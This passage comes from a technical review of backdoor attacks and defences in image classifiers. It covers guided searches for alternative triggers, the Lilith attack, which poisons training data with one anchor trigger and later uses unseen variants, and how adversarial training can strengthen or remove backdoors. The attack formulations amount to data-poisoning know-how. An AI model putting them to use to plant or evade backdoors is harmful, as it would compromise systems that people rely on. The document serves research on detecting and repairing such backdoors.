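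To look for them, they first estimate the direction in which the original trigger moves a picture's features. Let $R(x)$ be the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The researchers average $R$ over correctly classified clean pictures to get $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and over the same pictures with the trigger to get $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The backdoor direction is

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}.$$

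They then run PGD on each picture to solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),t\big)+\beta\,R(x+\delta)\cdot d.$$

The first term is the ordinary targeted-attack objective. The second, weighted by $\beta$, favors perturbations that move the features along $d$. With $\beta=0$, the method is plain targeted PGD.

Moving features along $d$ changes the network's prediction. In a network with a patch backdoor, the researchers shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures without altering the pictures themselves. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% when the shift was 0.6 times as large as the one the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% when it was equally large.

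On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the guided search succeeded for 92% to 100% of pictures with a budget of 32/255. The researchers then repaired such networks with two defences and searched again. BAN fine-tunes a network while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation uses a second network to guide the repair.

| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: alternative triggers | After distillation: original trigger | After distillation: alternative triggers |
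|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after defences, which is higher than any figure in this table. Rates above 90% appear in another test, where the researchers fine-tuned the network on alternative triggers with correct labels and then searched again. Within a budget of 8/255, new perturbations succeeded on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures for the first three backdoors, but on 10% for the input-aware one.

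### Does the search really go through the backdoor?

Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers must exist. The argument begins with an assumption, that a trigger keeps working under most small random changes to the triggered picture:

$$\Pr\big[F_\theta(T(x)+\delta)=t\big]\ge 1-\eta\quad\text{for random }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is small. This is reasonable, since a useful trigger has to survive image compression and resizing. It also means that many slightly altered copies of the trigger work. But it does not imply that visibly different patterns work, which is the more interesting claim.

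The argument for visibly different triggers relies on the network having far fewer features than pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and $R(x)$ has 512. If the network were linear, at least 2,560 independent directions of change would leave the features unchanged, and adding any of them to the trigger would give a different pattern with the same effect. Real networks are only roughly linear, and only over small distances. The researchers also assume that the trigger moves most pictures along $d$ and that other influences on the target score are small. These assumptions make alternative triggers plausible but do not prove that poisoning always creates visibly different ones.

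More seriously, the researchers did not run the targeted search on clean networks. They tested only the original trigger there, and it produced the target class at about the rate expected from guessing. The search would almost certainly have succeeded there too, since PGD is designed to fool ordinary networks. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD fooled an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network 99.9% of the time with changes of about 12 levels per pixel value. The rates of 63% to 87% on repaired networks are therefore no higher than one would expect if the repair had removed the backdoor completely.

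The guided search is meant to help by favouring perturbations that follow the backdoor direction, $d$. Abad and colleagues found that, in the network's final layer, moving along $d$ mainly raises the target class's score. Any perturbation that raises this score will therefore tend to line up with $d$, whether or not it uses the backdoor. Plain targeted PGD had fairly similar alignment and success. Within 8/255, it reached the target class for 98.2% of images on the CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. Abad and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that both searches can reach the same region, but it could equally mean that the guidance does not single out the backdoor.

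Their definition of the region makes this harder to settle. In the main argument, the region contains every set of features that the network labels as the target class, so if airplanes are the target, a genuine photograph of an airplane lies in the "backdoor region". A narrower test would remove from $d$ the direction that leads to genuine target-class pictures, then check whether the rest still helps the search more on backdoored networks than on clean ones. Each alternative trigger is also a perturbation computed for one picture with access to the network, and an attacker who can do that has little need for a backdoor. The researchers leave finding a single alternative pattern that works on many pictures to future work.

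### One trigger in training and others in use

*Lilith* (Feng, Su et al., 2026) studies patterns that work on many pictures. The attacker poisons the training data with one trigger, the anchor, and later uses a family of other triggers that the victim's network has never seen. They have no access to the victim's network or its data, and design everything on a surrogate.

The attacker first optimises the anchor so that triggered pictures form a compact cluster in feature space, well inside the target class. The attacker then looks for variants whose pictures fall near the same cluster. Feng and colleagues define a variant's reach $\rho$ as the distance from the anchor's centre to the variant's centre, plus the radius that contains nearly all of the variant's pictures. Let $\gamma$ be the target class's lead over the next class at the anchor's centre, and suppose that no class score changes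 by more than $c$ per unit of distance. Then the variant works on all the pictures within that radius if

$$2c\rho<\gamma.$$

The factor of 2 allows for the target score falling while another score rises. With $\gamma=10$ and $c=1$, pictures can lie up to 5 units from the anchor's centre. A variant centred 2 units away with a radius of 2 reaches 4 units from the anchor's centre, so it works. The attacker cannot check the condition on the victim's network and has to assume that the surrogate is similar enough.

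With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the anchor succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen triggers 97.1%. The unseen triggers also stayed at 90% or higher across five datasets and five network designs when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the data. The researchers then replaced the generator that normally proposes variants:

| Source of the unseen triggers, CIFAR-10 | Average success rate |
|---|---|
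| Trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variations of the anchor, screened by their features | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variations of the anchor | 91.4% |
| Random variations of the anchor, not screened | 75.0% |
| Variations outside the permitted set of directions | 10.1% |

Screening raised the success of random variations by 18.5 points, which supports the claim that features matter. The evenly spread variations did almost as well with no screening listed, so staying near the anchor may matter almost as much. The last row is evidence that the backdoor does not respond to just any change.

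*Lilith* supports the idea that one backdoor can have many triggers better than the per-picture searches do, because each variant is a fixed pattern. But the attacker designs the anchor to allow this, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary patch backdoor. The main results also omit how often the triggers work on a benign network. The attacker optimises them towards the target class, and they change pixel values by up to 27 levels on average, so some may be ordinary universal perturbations. Defences that reshape the network's features suppressed the trigger family more than defences that clean the input, but they often reduced accuracy more.

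### When adversarial training helps the attacker

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone perturbs the picture. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that it also made networks more vulnerable to backdoor triggers. They placed a small sticker on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and trained one network normally and one adversarially on the same data. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two photographic datasets.

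| Data | Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

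Adversarial training also made weaker attacks practical. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the full sticker's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method that guarantees resistance to small perturbations also raised backdoor success on digits, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Weng and colleagues explain this using the distinction Ilyas and colleagues drew between robust and non-robust features. An adversarially trained network can no longer rely on faint features, so it depends more on strong ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. A perturbation of 8 levels cannot erase a black-and-white sticker. The result also resembles the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, who added adversarial noise to the poisoned pictures so that their content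 was harder to learn than the trigger. In adversarial training, the victim adds such noise to every picture and renews it throughout training.

Adversarial robustness cannot be the only influence on backdoor success. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that smooth the network's features raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6% without improving adversarial robustness. On digits, the same layers lowered backdoor success from 17.2% to 9.6%.

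Weng and colleagues also found that the detectors of Tran and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues did much worse on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, while the repair method of Neural Cleanse did better. This method searches for a pattern that acts as the trigger, then fine-tunes the network to ignore it. For a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% after ordinary training and from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training. Fewer faint patterns can change an adversarially trained network's output, so the search may be more likely to find the real trigger. But in all these tests the poisoned images were relabelled for the ordinary networks and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the training.

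Labels could also matter for the main result. NeurIPS's meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class. The outcome can reverse when the poisoned pictures are mislabelled. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that such a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training on poisoned data, but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the share of poison grew, the adversarially trained network's training error rose from 2% to 33%, while its error on clean test data stayed between 2% and 6%. The network apparently had not learned most of the poisoned pictures, whose content, unlike that of correctly labelled poison, contradicts their labels.

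### Matching the training to the trigger

The effect of adversarial training on backdoors also depends on the size and type of the perturbations used. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They first repeated Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, using a 3×3-pixel checkerboard on correctly labelled pictures. Backdoor success rose to 100% as the perturbation budget grew to 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean pictures had dropped to about 70%. The budget that Weng and colleagues used lies in the range where adversarial training strengthens the backdoor.

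Gao and colleagues then trained against small pixel movements, like those of Xiao and colleagues, instead of changes in pixel values. To test whether the adversarial search was necessary, they also trained on random perturbations. The table shows results for random perturbations at the strength that gave about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training.

| Backdoor | Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Backdoor success |
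|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Adversarial, moved pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch | Random, moved pixels | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended image | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended image | Adversarial noise, 4 levels | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended image | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues think that moving pixels distorts a patch, so the network can't rely on the patch's exact form. Training against moved pixels did not work well when the trigger was an image blended over the whole picture, but training against faint adversarial noise did. These results and the ones on budgets suggest that adversarial training removes a trigger when the search can find changes that disrupt it. When it can't, the training mainly weakens the features that compete with the trigger.

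A defender does not know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%. Average accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%, a loss many users would find too large.

### Repairing a finished network

Adversarial examples can also repair a network that already has a backdoor, usually at a much smaller cost in accuracy. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, assume a defender who has the backdoored network and a clean set about 5% as large as its training data:

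1. Run an untargeted attack on the network to perturb each clean picture.
2. Fine-tune the network on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels.
3. Fine-tune it again on the clean pictures to restore accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.2%. WaNet's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Plain fine-tuning on the clean images reduced these rates to 6.5% and 12.8%, so the adversarial step accounted for about 5 points with the patch and 12 with WaNet. The adversarial step made a much larger difference on Tiny-ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left the patch's success rate at 99.3% and the adversarial version cut it to 1.7%.

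Because it uses different data, the repair can succeed where training from scratch failed. Weng and colleagues trained on poisoned data, in which the trigger still predicted the label. The repair uses pictures without the trigger, so the network gains nothing by learning to use it. The search also starts from a network that already responds to the trigger, so it may produce perturbations that resemble the trigger. Mu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Poisoning adds some of the trigger pattern to the target class's weights, and an attack that follows those weights reproduces part of the pattern.

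In Mu and colleagues' experiments, more than 40% of untargeted adversarial examples on backdoored networks landed in the target class, whereas on benign networks they spread evenly over the classes. Abad and colleagues found no such preference. On their CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, only 1.0% landed in the target class. The strength of the backdoor may explain the difference, since WaNet succeeded 99.5% of the time in Mu and colleagues' network and 60.3% in Abad and colleagues'. But Abad and colleagues' patch backdoor worked 97.3% of the time and showed no preference for the target class either. The attack settings may matter more. Abad and colleagues used a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255, while Mu and colleagues adjusted the perturbation to each backdoor. A larger budget may let the attack activate the backdoor instead of only pushing the input into the nearest class.

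Mu and colleagues also adapted the method for a defender who has only the poisoned training set. The defender starts with a random sample from it, repairs the network, and compares the repaired network's outputs with the original's. Pictures on which the two networks agree are probably clean, so they form the sample for the next round. This cut WaNet's success rate to 0.9%, but the patch still worked 11.3% of the time, because even a few poisoned pictures left in the sample can sustain a patch backdoor.

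### Shared adversarial examples

Most adversarial examples are unrelated to a backdoor, and training against all of them reduces accuracy. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) limits the training to shared adversarial examples, which cause the same wrong answer in the original and repaired networks. Suppose a trigger makes the original network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired network makes the same mistake, so the stop sign with the trigger is a shared adversarial example. The defender can therefore ignore perturbations that mislead only one of the networks or mislead them in different ways.

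The defender uses PGD to find a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each clean picture that misleads both networks and makes their outputs agree. With $\tilde y_i$ for the original network's wrong answer and $p_\theta$ for the repaired network's probabilities, the defender then lowers

$$\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The first term preserves accuracy. The second makes the repaired network less likely to repeat the original network's mistake, and the defender omits this term wherever the original was correct. The defender alternates between the two steps throughout the repair.

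On CIFAR-10, using a clean set 5% as large as the training data, Wei and colleagues' method cut a patch backdoor's success rate from 95.0% to 1.5% and a blended image's from 99.9% to 6.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. An earlier repair method, I-BAU, trains against universal perturbations, so it relies on one pattern working on every picture. It did about as well on the patch, but it left the input-aware backdoor, whose trigger depends on the picture, with a success rate of 63.4%. Wei and colleagues' method, which searches separately for each picture, reduced that rate to 1.3%.

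The repaired network can still misclassify triggered pictures even when the attack's success rate is low. With the blended image, it labelled 64.9% of them correctly and gave about 29% a wrong label other than the one the attacker wanted. The objective allows this because it only penalises repeating the original network's mistake. Such errors can still be dangerous even if they don't serve the attacker's plan, for example when a car classifies a stop sign as a warning sign.

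The method also needs a budget large enough to include the trigger. Wei and colleagues searched changes of up to 51 levels per pixel value. WaNet's largest change to a pixel averaged 44 levels on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked, and 89 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it failed. A repair based on Neural Cleanse, which limits the pattern's area but not its strength, cut WaNet's success rate on Tiny-ImageNet from 99.5% to 0.2%. Neural Cleanse had probably found an alternative trigger, as it did when Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet without its noise mode.
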